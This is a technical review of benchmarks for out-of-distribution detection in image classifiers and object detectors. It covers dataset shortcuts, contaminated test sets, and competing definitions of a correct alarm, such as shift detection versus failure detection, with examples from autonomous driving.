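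$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}z_{c,h,w},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(z_{c,h,w}-\mu_c)^2}.$$

Averaging over positions discards the arrangement of the strokes, so the resulting numbers describe a picture's style much better than its content. The method fitted a probability distribution to these numbers for the training images and gave a test image a high OOD score if its numbers were improbable. The AUROC was between 99.79% and 99.97% on all six OOD sets, which ranged from printed letters to photographs of places. MSP reached 88.77% on the letters. Part of the method's performance may come from its fine-tuning step, which makes the style statistics of the training images more compact.

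Their own detector, SEM, is instead meant to ignore style. It divides the probability of the network's final features, which mix content and style, by the probability of the first-layer statistics, so that the style should cancel. Ignoring this shortcut was a handicap on this benchmark. Against photographs of textures, SEM reached only 77.26%, while the style statistics alone reached 99.91%.

They then added house numbers and digits from postal envelopes to the ID side, so that an unfamiliar style no longer meant an unfamiliar class. The AUROC of the first-layer statistics fell to about 70% on near-OOD sets and 73% on far-OOD sets.

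### Why a smooth image gets a high likelihood

The best-known shortcut of this kind affected an older type of detector that needs no classifier. A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ over whole images, and the detector treats images with a low density as unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode one colour value of one pixel, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.464 bits and the house numbers needed 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house number had a density some $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

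The same thing happened with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and MNIST. The clothes needed 2.958 bits and the unfamiliar digits 1.833. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood, so unfamiliar images don't always get higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

A small example shows how it can arise. Some generative models, such as PixelCNN++, predict the pixels one after another, and the likelihood of the image is the product of all the predictions:

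$$\log_2 p(x)=\sum_i\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model trained on images of clothes predicts each pixel in a 100-pixel image from its neighbours. Flat background is easy to predict, so the model gives the correct value a probability of 1/2, which is a negative log-likelihood of 1 bit. The probability is 1/16 (4 bits) in fabric and 1/64 (6 bits) in pen strokes, which the training set lacks.

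| | Flat pixels | Other pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 40 × 1 bit | 60 × 4 bits | 280 bits |
| Handwritten digit | 80 × 1 bit | 20 × 6 bits | 200 bits |

The model predicts every stroke badly, but the digit is still $2^{80}$ times as likely as the shirt because most of the digit's image is background. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) gives the same explanation for PixelCNN++ and MNIST's black backgrounds. Ren and colleagues had already found, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), that background pixels dominate the likelihood in both datasets.

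Ren and colleagues corrected for this by taking the ratio of the model's likelihood to that of a second model that captures only the background statistics. If the second model needs 1 bit for a flat pixel and 6 bits for any other, the flat pixels cancel. The first model then saves 60 × (6 − 4) = 120 bits on the shirt and none on the digit, so the digit is scored as the outlier. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 8.9% for the plain likelihood on clothes against digits and 99.4% for the ratio, but also records a failed attempt to reproduce the ratio's results with the published code.

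In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà and colleagues isolated the cause using images that contain no objects. They started from random noise and smoothed it in steps by averaging blocks of pixels and enlarging the result to the original size. Simpler inputs got higher likelihoods, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts. Serrà and colleagues also compressed images with standard formats such as PNG and found that file size tracked likelihood so closely that it would detect OOD images about as well as the generative model. They therefore subtracted the compressed size $C(x)$ from the model's code length, giving the score $-\log p(x)-C(x)$. According to *What makes an image realistic?* (2024), this makes the problem virtually disappear.

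Most current detectors use classifiers, so this problem is partly historical, but it still matters for anyone who wants to monitor a vehicle's camera with a generative model. Fog smooths an image, so by the arithmetic above, such a model could score a foggy road as more ordinary than a clear one.

### Known objects in the test sets

A test set can also mislead if some of its images are in-distribution (ID). For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve test sets used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and excluded unclear cases.

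| OOD set | Share of images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps were evident from the class names. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Others were accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

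Such errors penalise good detectors more than poor ones. One OOD photograph showed a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it correctly rejected the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 (here the share of OOD images accepted) fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score.

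SSB-hard supplies most of the near-OOD images in OpenOOD v1.5. A detector that treated the 41.6% of its images containing a known object as ordinary images, and ranked every other image perfectly, would reach an AUROC of about 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% ≈ 79% (this reference's own calculation). Rozumnyi and colleagues report 92.7% for their most accurate network, EVA02-L, with the ViM score, so this detector must give high OOD scores to many images that contain a known object. That can be sensible where the known object is small and in a corner, but part of the score then reflects something other than the absence of known classes.

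Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 64 classes, and inspected every image. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest from seven other kinds of source, including food photographs, nursing-home interiors and Flickr. Inspecting the images fixes the labels but doesn't remove the differences between collections. Their definition also doesn't work for whole street scenes. Nearly every street scene contains a car or a person, so it would count as ID even with a sofa in the middle of the lane.

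### ImageNet-OOD and the gains that disappeared

ImageNet-OOD was an attempt to fix both problems. Yang and colleagues at Princeton started from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K and was collected through the same process. They removed the thousand ID classes and every class above or below them in the label hierarchy, because a broader class such as "frozen dessert" includes pictures of ice cream, which is an ID class. They also removed all organisms, because the hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't linked to the class "cattle". Finally, they left out classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of an ID class.

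That left 5,074 classes, too many to compare with a thousand others by hand. The researchers therefore concentrated on classes that share a parent with an ID class, as ovens and coffee makers do with microwaves. They spent 20 hours looking at samples from these and discarding classes that a person could confuse with a known one. For example, they removed "aqualung" because a scuba diver, which is a known class, nearly always wears one. After a final six-hour review, 31,807 images of 637 classes remained. As a result, the set contains no animals, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would flag the kangaroo.

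They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table shows five of the detectors. Max-Logit uses the classifier's largest output before the softmax, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between the image's features and a class. ASH-B is a variant of ASH.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
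|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from another collection, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B trailed MSP by 0.3 points, ViM had no lead, and the largest gain over MSP by any detector was 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine. Differences in image content may explain this. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP, ViM tended to flag those that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text, and OpenImage-O appears to have more of both.

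In the last two columns, the ID images show known classes in an unfamiliar style. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, origami, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. All nine detectors scored below 50%, so they usually rated a rendition of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. Much smaller changes can also affect the ratings. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph as more ordinary than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more ordinary than only 61.6%. With MSP, the figure stayed above 95%.

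If a classifier often gets drawings wrong, a detector is arguably right to flag them. Yang and colleagues therefore also scored failure detection, which rewards detectors for flagging images the classifier gets wrong. MSP came first in all five comparisons. For ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD, it reached 86.9%, ahead of Max-Cosine at 84.8% and ASH-B at 81.0%.

Max-Logit was slightly better than MSP at new-class detection on the same images, and splitting the ID images into correctly classified and misclassified ones showed why. The two detectors separated correctly classified images from unknown objects about equally well (86.9% for MSP and 86.3% for Max-Logit). Max-Logit's advantage came from the misclassified images, to which it gave more ordinary scores. This improves its result on a new-class benchmark, where a misclassified car still counts as a known class, but in a vehicle it means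 that more of the classifier's mistakes pass without an alarm.

MSP's lead in failure detection isn't very surprising, since it measures the classifier's own uncertainty. The tests also cover only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM and the Mahalanobis score clearly beat MSP on NINCO when the network was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Mahalanobis-type scores were also best for six of eight networks on Fi-ImageNet, and although their lead was small, a difference between collections can't explain it. The safer conclusion is that gains on a pair like ImageNet-1K and OpenImage-O need confirming on matched images, where only some of them persist.

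### Detection that depends on an artefact's colour

Even when all the images come from one source, the result can depend on a property of the novel objects that the benchmark was not meant to test, such as their color. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied classifiers for skin lesions, chest X-rays and industrial parts. The OOD images contained something the training images lacked, such as ink marks on the skin. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The lesions are also reddish, so the marks that resembled them were easier to detect, contrary to the usual assumption that similarity makes detection harder.

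Images with red marks might differ in other ways from images with black ones, so the researchers recoloured the calibration charts in some of the photographs, turning reddish charts black and dark ones the colour of skin lesions. Most detectors still did worse on charts that did not match the lesions' colour. The researchers also added small grey squares to the X-rays. Detectors did better on bright squares when the network had been trained on normal images, in which the heart is bright, and better on dark squares when it was trained again on images with darkened hearts.

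Most of the 40 detectors they tested showed the effect. For real ink marks and charts, a colour mismatch lowered AUROC by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for those that use the classifier's output. Their explanation is that colour changes mostly lie along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score discounts those directions, so even a large change adds little distance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several detectors, but random colour changes during training did not reliably help.

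Purple ink, one of the overlooked marks, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points. However, colour affected detection only for small artefacts. Charts that covered more than a tenth of the image were easy to detect in any colour. The study did not include road scenes, but if colour has the same effect there, an AUROC measured on orange cones and red debris would be a poor guide to how well a detector finds grey chains.

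### Checks a benchmark can run

Benchmark makers can look for shortcuts before they test any detector. The easiest way is to run a few scores that can't recognise objects, such as the smoothness score or the compressed file size, and publish their AUROC next to the detectors'. O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024) describe another suitable score in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*. They split an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, convert each block into frequencies and count the leading digits of the resulting numbers. In natural images, these digits follow Benford's law, in which 1 is the most common and 9 the rarest. Blur, fog and low contrast usually increased the deviation from that law, but moderate noise did not. They doubt that the method can detect new classes, which makes it a good baseline, because if it separates two datasets, the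 classes are probably not the reason.

When smoothness alone reaches an AUROC of 95.7% on a benchmark pair, a detector's score of 96% is almost no evidence that it uses anything else. An AUROC far below 50% is also a warning, because a detector could use the cue in reverse. An AUROC near 50% rules out only that one statistic as a shortcut.

Simple statistics can also catch inputs that more complex detectors miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 "unit tests" from artificial images, including plain black, white or grey ones like those a camera might produce when it fails or is covered. ViM and the Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, both accepted every black image, while MSP rejected them all.

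An untrained network can reveal cues that nobody has thought to write a formula for. Because it has not learned anything about the ID set, every detector should score about 50% unless the ID and OOD images differ in such cues. Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, using ordinary ImageNet-1K images as the ID set. The detectors scored above 50% on heavily blurred images and below 50% on noisy images and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Scores on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 50%, which is good evidence that its images differ from the ID set in little besides their classes.

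Using matched sources prevents most shortcuts but leaves fewer images to choose from. ImageNet-OOD had to exclude all living things, and Fi-ImageNet has only 655 photographs. With EVA02-L, the best detector for each set accepted 16.9% of the NINCO images as known, 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet. Matching can't explain all of that difference, because human labellers had already mislabelled the Fi-ImageNet photographs.

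For a road benchmark, matching the image pairs would mean filming the same stretch of road with the same camera a few minutes apart, once with a chain across it and once without. Pasting a chain into the empty-road footage would not be an adequate substitute, because the pasted edges could also become a shortcut.

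## Familiar objects in changed conditions: flag them or handle them

Two films of the same road, shot a few minutes apart, have the same weather. If only the second shows a chain, a detector that reacts only to that film must be reacting to the chain. A deployed vehicle drives the road in sun, rain and fog, and most of what it meets is familiar. Suppose its camera records a pedestrian in fog. "Pedestrian" is a training class, but the image looks unlike the training images, and the perception model may or may not recognise the person. Researchers disagree about whether the detector should raise an alarm.

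### Three definitions of a correct alarm

In full-spectrum detection, the foggy image counts as ID, because a pedestrian is a known class whatever the weather. An alarm is correct only if the object belongs to no known class. Yang and colleagues introduced this setting in the same paper where they tested first-layer statistics on handwritten digits. They argued that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so a benchmark shouldn't reward a detector for rejecting images the model should handle. Such rejections are also impractical in driving, because fog can last all morning and a car that stops for every unusual-looking frame is useless.

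In shift detection, an alarm is correct if conditions differ from a reference. Researchers usually use the training data as the reference, but a manufacturer would do better to use the conditions in which it has validated the system. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a car that learned to recognise objects by day and now drives at night. The objects are familiar, but the system will probably perform worse, and nobody has measured by how much.

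In failure detection, an alarm is correct if the model's output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the inputs it gets right,

$$\mathcal D_f=\{x\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and they call the task out-of-model-scope detection. Their argument is that a monitor exists to stop wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system. Whether the input was unusual matters only as a clue.

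The three definitions give the same result for a kangaroo if none of the validated conditions include one, since a model without that class can't identify it correctly, but they give different results for familiar objects. For example, a test set might contain 100 frames of pedestrians in fog denser than any the manufacturer has validated. The model handles 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. A detector raises an alarm on 40 frames, including 15 that the model handles wrongly and 25 that it handles correctly.

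| Definition | An alarm is correct if | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Frames judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum detection | the object belongs to no known class | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Shift detection | the conditions are not validated | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Failure detection | the model's output is wrong | 15 | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The last column counts correct alarms plus frames that the detector rightly left alone. All 40 alarms are false under the full-spectrum definition and correct under the shift-detection definition. Switching the detector off would raise its full-spectrum result to 100 and lower its shift-detection result to 0. Its failure-detection result would rise from 70 to 80, because there would be 25 fewer false alarms and only 15 more missed errors. The column gives a needless alarm and an unnoticed error equal weight, which few engineers would accept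 when pedestrians are involved.

### What happens when shifted images count as ID

Zhang and colleagues tested full-spectrum detection on ImageNet-1K. They kept the standard benchmark's OOD images and added three collections of images from known classes to the ID side. They took 10,000 artificially corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. They also used all of ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-V2, a later sample of photographs of the same thousand classes.

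Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. MSP dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%, and SHE, which compares an image's features with stored class patterns, dropped from 73.78% to 61.21%. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups, fell the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%, which put it ahead of MSP. The best near-OOD result was 69.66%, from SHE on a classifier trained with AugMix, an augmentation method that had also helped in the standard test.

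Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to flag known objects because of harmless changes in appearance. They object to this because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and because a classifier that declines to answer whenever the detector flags an input loses answers it would have got right.

The second objection depends on how many of those answers would have been right. The standard ResNet-50 classified 76.18% of the ID images correctly in the standard test and 54.35% in the full-spectrum test. In the full-spectrum test, it therefore misclassified almost half of the images that a detector was supposed to not flag.

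Consider an ideal failure detector, which gives every wrong output the same high score and every right output the same low score. All OOD images get the high score, so it ranks them above every correctly classified ID image and ties with every misclassified one. Its AUROC, by this reference's own calculation, would be

$$0.7618+\tfrac12\times0.2382\approx 88\%$$

in the standard test and

$$0.5435+\tfrac12\times0.4565\approx 77\%$$

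in the full-spectrum test. It would lose 11 points without raising a single alarm on an image that the classifier handled correctly. MSP lost 15, so some of its loss probably does come from reacting to harmless changes. But a fall of about 10 points, on its own, doesn't show that a detector has done anything a vehicle's engineers would mind.

The proportions of the test set matter too. In their earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues included an energy score, which combines all the classifier's raw outputs into one number. In the ordinary test against printed letters, its AUROC was 99.67%. When house numbers and digits from postal envelopes also counted as ID, the AUROC fell to 25.49%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

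The ID set then held 10,000 original images and 35,330 shifted ones. A detector that rated every original digit as more ordinary than the letters, and every shifted digit as more unusual, would score 10,000/45,330, or 22%. So the energy score may have separated the original digits from the letters about as well as before. With 1,000 shifted images instead of 35,330, the same detector would have scored about 91%. Anyone who builds a full-spectrum benchmark for driving has to decide what share of its ID frames should be foggy, and that choice can change the result more than most new detectors do.

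### Why a perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues tested whether methods that detect OOD inputs well also catch errors well. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained the ID test images with changed brightness, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. Using two network architectures for each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

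They began with an impossibly perfect detector that flags every OOD image and no ID image, and asked what share of the model's errors it would catch. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median was below 93%. The detector therefore missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these scenarios, because the model had made those errors on ID images. It caught an even smaller share for changed conditions and adversarial images. It also flagged many of those images that the model had classified correctly, which can't happen with new classes.

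In their brightness example, a ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 55.2% after they multiplied the brightness by three. Each version of the test set has 10,000 images, so the model made 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright images. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the bright images and none of the originals. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but 5,520 of its 10,000 alarms would be for images the model classified correctly (this reference's own calculation).

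These percentages depend on the test containing as many OOD images as ordinary ones. If the model were given 10,000 ordinary images and only 10 of unknown classes, it would make 640 errors, and the perfect detector of unknown classes would catch 10 of them, less than 2%. Real roads are closer to this ratio than to an even split, so the reported 7% if anything overstates how much OOD detection helps. But counting errors ignores their severity, and one unnoticed chain may be worse than hundreds of brief mix-ups between a van and a truck.

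In a second experiment they compared six real monitors in pairs over all 54 scenarios, once by how well they detected OOD images and once by how well they detected errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, helped most clearly with detecting errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD result could therefore pick the wrong one for detecting errors.

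The experiment provides limited evidence about vehicles. The pictures were tiny, and for the five monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one that best balanced precision and recall. A developer can find that threshold only with labelled examples of what the monitor should catch. They also found a small improvement from leaving misclassified images out of the monitor's training data. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all 50,000 training images, but the ResNet-34 classifier got 127 of them wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

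### One score for preventing and catching errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reach a similar position from a wider survey. They describe four research communities that all say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes but test their methods with different metrics and data. OOD researchers use new classes and label images as outliers without checking whether the classifier was wrong. Researchers who study the classifier's mistakes mostly use ordinary test images, where conditions haven't changed. Neither group usually tests familiar objects in changed conditions, such as pedestrians in fog.

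They also point out a problem with measuring failure detection by AUROC. Some detectors require changing how the classifier is trained, which can make it less accurate. If the additional errors are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up even though the whole system has become worse. They propose the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) instead. To calculate it, one ranks the images by confidence and measures the error rate among those above each possible cut-off. The AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

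Suppose a model's outputs on five foggy frames, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The error rates after one to five frames are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is 0.20. A better detector would rank the first error one place lower, giving right, right, right, wrong, wrong. The error rates would be 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC would fall to 0.13. If the model instead learned to handle the third frame, only the last output would be wrong and the AURC would fall to 0.04. The AURC therefore falls both when a model handles fog better and when it is better at flagging the frames it can't handle.

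Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from all four communities on new classes, corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, using tissue scans and wildlife photographs among other data. A simple softmax baseline, essentially MSP, was the best method overall. MSP also led in failure detection in the ImageNet-OOD study. Neither study used road scenes, and a wrong label does not necessarily lead to a crash, so judging a monitor by crashes would be a stricter standard.

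### The case for detecting the change itself

In failure detection, the detector should flag whatever the deployed model fails to predict correctly. Averly and Chao proposed such a model-specific approach in 2023 for both new classes and changed conditions. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, object that each model then has its own criteria for rejecting the same data. The approach also requires a good trained model, and it does not help someone who only wants to know whether a camera has developed a fault.

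Their own detector, CovariateFlow, needs no classifier. It blurs the image to separate broad shapes from fine detail, and a generative model learns which fine detail normally accompanies which shapes. Noise or a defocused lens changes the detail but leaves the shapes much the same. Because likelihood alone can be high for unfamiliar images, they combine it with a measure of how steeply the likelihood changes around the image. They tested it on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. Their formal definition of covariate shift assumes that the distribution of broad shapes stays the same, which fits sensor noise better than dense fog, which also washes out large areas of the picture.

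Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison of ordinary detectors on this task in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They scored 21 detectors on flagging images of known classes after various kinds of change. Three of their test sets were ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, which Zhang and colleagues had put on the ID side, so they counted alarms on these images as successes where Zhang and colleagues had counted them as errors.

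GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, shows how that reversal can change the ranking. It was three points behind MSP in the standard near-OOD test but two points ahead in the full-spectrum test, at 62.70%. One likely reason is that it reacts less to renditions. When Mondal and colleagues asked detectors to flag ImageNet-R, GradNorm reached only 69.66%, against 80.51% for MSP and 87.64% for the nearest-neighbour score. A buyer can't say which of these detectors is better without first deciding whether the system should flag or handle a familiar object that looks different.

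Detectors also did much better on some changes than on others. Most scored between 77% and 88% on ImageNet-C, but none reached 59% on ImageNet-V2, where the photographs differ only in how people collected them. A detector that misses such a small change can't assure users that conditions still match the test data, even if the change may not deserve an alarm.

### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Wang and colleagues want models that cope with changed conditions and detectors that notice when they don't. Their metric, Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA), counts two kinds of decision as correct at a given threshold. The detector may accept an image that the model classifies correctly, or flag an OOD image that the model classifies wrongly. In their notation,

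$$\text{OAA}_i=\frac{p_i^{c_i}+p_i^{c_o}}{|\mathcal D_{\text{id}}|+|\mathcal D_{\text{ood}}|},$$

where the two terms on top are the numbers of correct decisions of each kind at threshold $i$, and the bottom is the total number of test images. Here "OOD" includes known classes in changed conditions. Averaging over all thresholds gives the mean OAA.

On the 100 foggy frames, the detector in the table accepts 55 correct outputs and flags 15 wrong ones, so its OAA is 70%, the same as its share of right decisions under failure detection. A shifted image earns credit if the model handles it well and the detector accepts it, as advocates of full-spectrum detection want, or if the model gets it wrong and the detector flags it. OAA and failure detection differ on ordinary images, because flagging a misclassified pedestrian on a clear day earns no credit under OAA.

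In the reported results, OAA ranks detectors differently from AUROC. Max-Logit was better than MSP at telling shifted images from ordinary ones, by three points on ImageNet-C and six on ImageNet-R, but MSP was slightly ahead on mean OAA, at 0.661 against 0.658. That gap is tiny, and the mean includes thresholds that nobody would use. The bigger weakness is that a detector that never flags anything scores 80% on the foggy frames, ten points more than one that catches three quarters of the errors. OAA gives the two aims equal weight, which is more appropriate for a photo library than for a car.

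### When each definition suits a vehicle

If a manufacturer has tested its vehicle in light fog and found an acceptable error rate, an alarm about light fog is unnecessary. It can also do harm, since engineers who expect many false alarms may weaken the response to every alarm, as Uber did with its one-second delay. Full-spectrum detection is the right test for such conditions, but the shifted images it treats as in-distribution should come from conditions that the model has been shown to handle. A set on which the classifier is right 54% of the time doesn't represent validated conditions.

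The case for shift detection is strongest beyond the validated range, where the error rate is unknown, but it is hard to decide where the boundary should be. In the brightness example, accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as Guérin and colleagues doubled, tripled and quadrupled the brightness, with no obvious step at which the images became OOD. The severity of the change also has a large effect on detection scores. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 67.92% for Max-Logit on ImageNet-C, while Mondal and colleagues report 82.38%. Both used a ResNet-50, and their figures for ImageNet-R are almost identical, so the most likely explanation is that one ImageNet-C sample contained stronger corruptions.

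Guérin and colleagues mention the option of calling a whole set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen by the user. They set this aside because it can't determine whether a single image is OOD. This is less of a drawback for weather, because fog affects every frame for minutes at a time. A manufacturer could measure accuracy at several densities of fog, find the density at which accuracy becomes unacceptable, and have the vehicle estimate the density over a few seconds. Measuring is necessary because people may misjudge by eye how much a change affects the model, as with the purple ink on the skin photographs.

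Detecting the fog itself also gives the car more time to react. A failure detector can react to a pedestrian only after the model has produced an output for them. Suppose the fog hides people until they are 40 metres away, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it needs about 29 metres to stop. That leaves 11 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, to notice the error and start braking. If an earlier fog alarm had slowed the car to 10 metres per second, it would need 7 metres to stop, leaving 3.3 seconds. NHTSA's review of the Tesla crashes raised the same problem of late warnings.

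Failure detection is better suited to errors that arise in ordinary conditions and show in the output early enough to act on. If a pedestrian has an odd outline on a clear afternoon, there is no shift in conditions for a shift detector to pick up, but the classifier may give two labels similar scores while there is still room to slow down. Failure detection does not work when the model misses the person entirely, because there is no output to assess.

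A vehicle can therefore use both kinds of alarm, but a single score for foggy frames can't show how well a detector provides each one. A benchmark could avoid choosing between them by reporting four counts at each level of severity: wrong outputs with an alarm, right outputs with an alarm, wrong outputs without an alarm and right outputs without an alarm. For the 100 frames above, these counts are 15, 25, 5 and 55, and every number in the table can be calculated from them.

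## Unknown objects that an object detector never reports

A classifier makes a prediction for every image, so an OOD score can always be computed. Vehicles and robots mostly rely on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name its class. An object detector can miss an unknown object completely, and then there is no box to compute an OOD score for.

### From an image to a scored box

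Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The network produces many candidate boxes, often about a thousand, each with a probability for every known class.
2. It discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold $t^*$. Developers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on ID test images.
3. Many object detectors then remove duplicates, keeping only the most confident of several boxes that overlap heavily.
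4. The OOD score rates each remaining box, and a second threshold, $\tau$, determines whether the box keeps its class name or counts as OOD.

Training makes unknown objects less likely to get through the first two steps. Anything without a label counts as background, so an object detector explicitly learns not to detect unlabelled classes, as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*.

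The confidence threshold also discards the unknown objects that scores such as MSP are best able to detect. Suppose $t^*$ is 0.5 and the object detector gives a kangaroo a probability of 0.40 for its top class, "pedestrian". MSP would rate the kangaroo as unusual because that probability is low, but the object detector has already discarded the box for the same reason. The unknown objects that reach the OOD score are mainly those that the object detector misclassifies with high confidence.

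An unknown object triggers an alarm only if it gets a box and the score then flags that box:

$$P(\text{alarm})=P(\text{box})\times P(\text{flag}\mid\text{box}).$$

AUROC compares the scores of the boxes a detector reports, so an object that the detector misses altogether cannot lower it.

### The VOS benchmark

Most researchers in this field use a benchmark named after VOS, a training method that Du and colleagues published in 2022. They trained object detectors on Pascal-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or on BDD100K, a set of frames from driving videos. They then tested the detectors on parts of COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs, chosen to contain no known class. The benchmark counts every box on an in-distribution (ID) image as correct and every box on an out-of-distribution (OOD) image as wrong, without checking whether the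 box is on an unknown object. AUROC measures how well the score separates the two groups of boxes. Unknown objects that the detector doesn't report have no effect on AUROC, though Du discusses them in an appendix to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025).

The benchmark is still the standard. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, report AUROCs from 91.5% to 97.5%. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, reach 94.6% to 98.5% by checking whether SAM 3, a large pretrained model, detects the same class in the same place as their object detector. The object detector predicted nothing in 37% to 76% of the OOD images, depending on the datasets. They present this as reducing computing time, because SAM 3's detection stage doesn't have to run on those images.

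Montoya and colleagues found known classes in the OOD images. People or parts of people appear in 106 of the images and dining tables in 142, often where the labels cover only the cutlery and food. In one OpenImages photograph, SAM 3 correctly confirmed a bottle, which is a known class, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

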